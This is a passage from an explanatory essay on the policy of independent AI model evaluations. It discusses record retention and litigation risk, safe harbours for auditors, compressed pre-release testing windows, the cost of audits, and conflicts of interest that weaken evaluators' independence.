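The publishers could ask for those 20 million chats only because OpenAI still had them, and lawyers at other companies have probably noticed. In the United States, a company may generally delete files on a routine schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit, so a short schedule is an easy way to limit what it might have to hand over in one.

Nobody can measure how many test records have disappeared because of concern about lawsuits, since no company announces it. But that concern has influenced documents. Gebru and colleagues took direct legal questions out of their datasheet after advice from outside lawyers, and NIST's first outline would have let organisations leave out "legally compromising" facts.

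Old records can also help the company that kept them. If a customer claimed that the developer had ignored an obvious danger, 100 transcripts and a dated threshold would be better evidence of care than a manager's memory. A compulsory minimum retention period would also help honest developers, because no engineer would have to defend keeping an awkward file.

A common proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want one for good-faith safety research and auditing, open only to auditors who follow established best practices, and they warn against creating situations where nobody is liable. Their safe harbour would mostly protect auditors. California's SB 813 helps developers a little by allowing courts to consider certain audits.

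A broader safe harbour for developers would be harder to justify if it kept evidence from people who had been harmed. American aviation law offers a possible compromise. Litigants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which include its conclusions about probable cause, in a civil suit for damages, but they can generally use the factual material its investigators collect. An AI law could similarly protect an auditor's opinions from use in lawsuits while leaving the raw outputs available to both sides. Developers would then have less reason to avoid candid reviews, and injured people would still have access to the facts.

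### The cost of time

Storage is cheap, and audit fees are modest for the largest companies. The state laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, their most basic audit would cost such a company at most 0.06 per cent of a year's revenue, and even a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2 per cent. These are rough estimates by people who favour audits, and they leave out the developer's own staff time. Still, they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before the fee became a serious obstacle. The Commission expects its standardisation reform to save businesses €300 million a year, according to Eunews, but that figure covers products of every kind and does not show the cost of keeping AI records.

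Time before a release is much more valuable. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted for their work, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, or four weeks. A developer that delayed its launch by that long could lose more than half of the seven weeks that a leading model typically spends at the top.

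Developers behave as if they had done this calculation. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

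This obstacle has already weakened real evaluations. Record-keeping partly remedies this without delaying the launch, because auditors can study stored outputs afterward. They couldn't prevent the release of a dangerous model, but they could find the three grading errors in our example within weeks, in time for the developer to add safeguards.

### Auditors who need the developers' goodwill

Few people can audit a frontier model well, and the work requires many kinds of expertise. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and they recommend that audits also examine a company's internal incentives.

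A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of auditors could be overcome. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and three audit teams each spend 20 business days on every model. The work would take 6 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 1,440 team days a year, enough to occupy six or seven teams full-time. Staffing would still be difficult because releases cluster, specialists can't be in two laboratories at once, and people with the right skills can usually earn more by working for a developer.

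Keeping evaluators independent is the harder problem, because developers choose most of them and pay many of them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that this could repeat the failure of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

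Some conflicts of interest are easy to see. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict. A reader of Accenture's findings would want to know about the partnership, though it doesn't mean the work will be poor.

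Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that a developer can't look for an easier auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the government use federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from developers, for its own assessments.

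These changes would help, but money is only part of the problem. Although METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its work, it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Pooled funding wouldn't remove that dependence, because each developer could still decide whom to admit. A letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators in September 2026 addresses the problem more directly. The signatories asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff, and leave them full editorial control.

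Developers can ignore a letter, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. He is probably right about the average company, but a minimum of 20 business days and a right to see the transcripts would have given SecureBio far more than it got by agreement.
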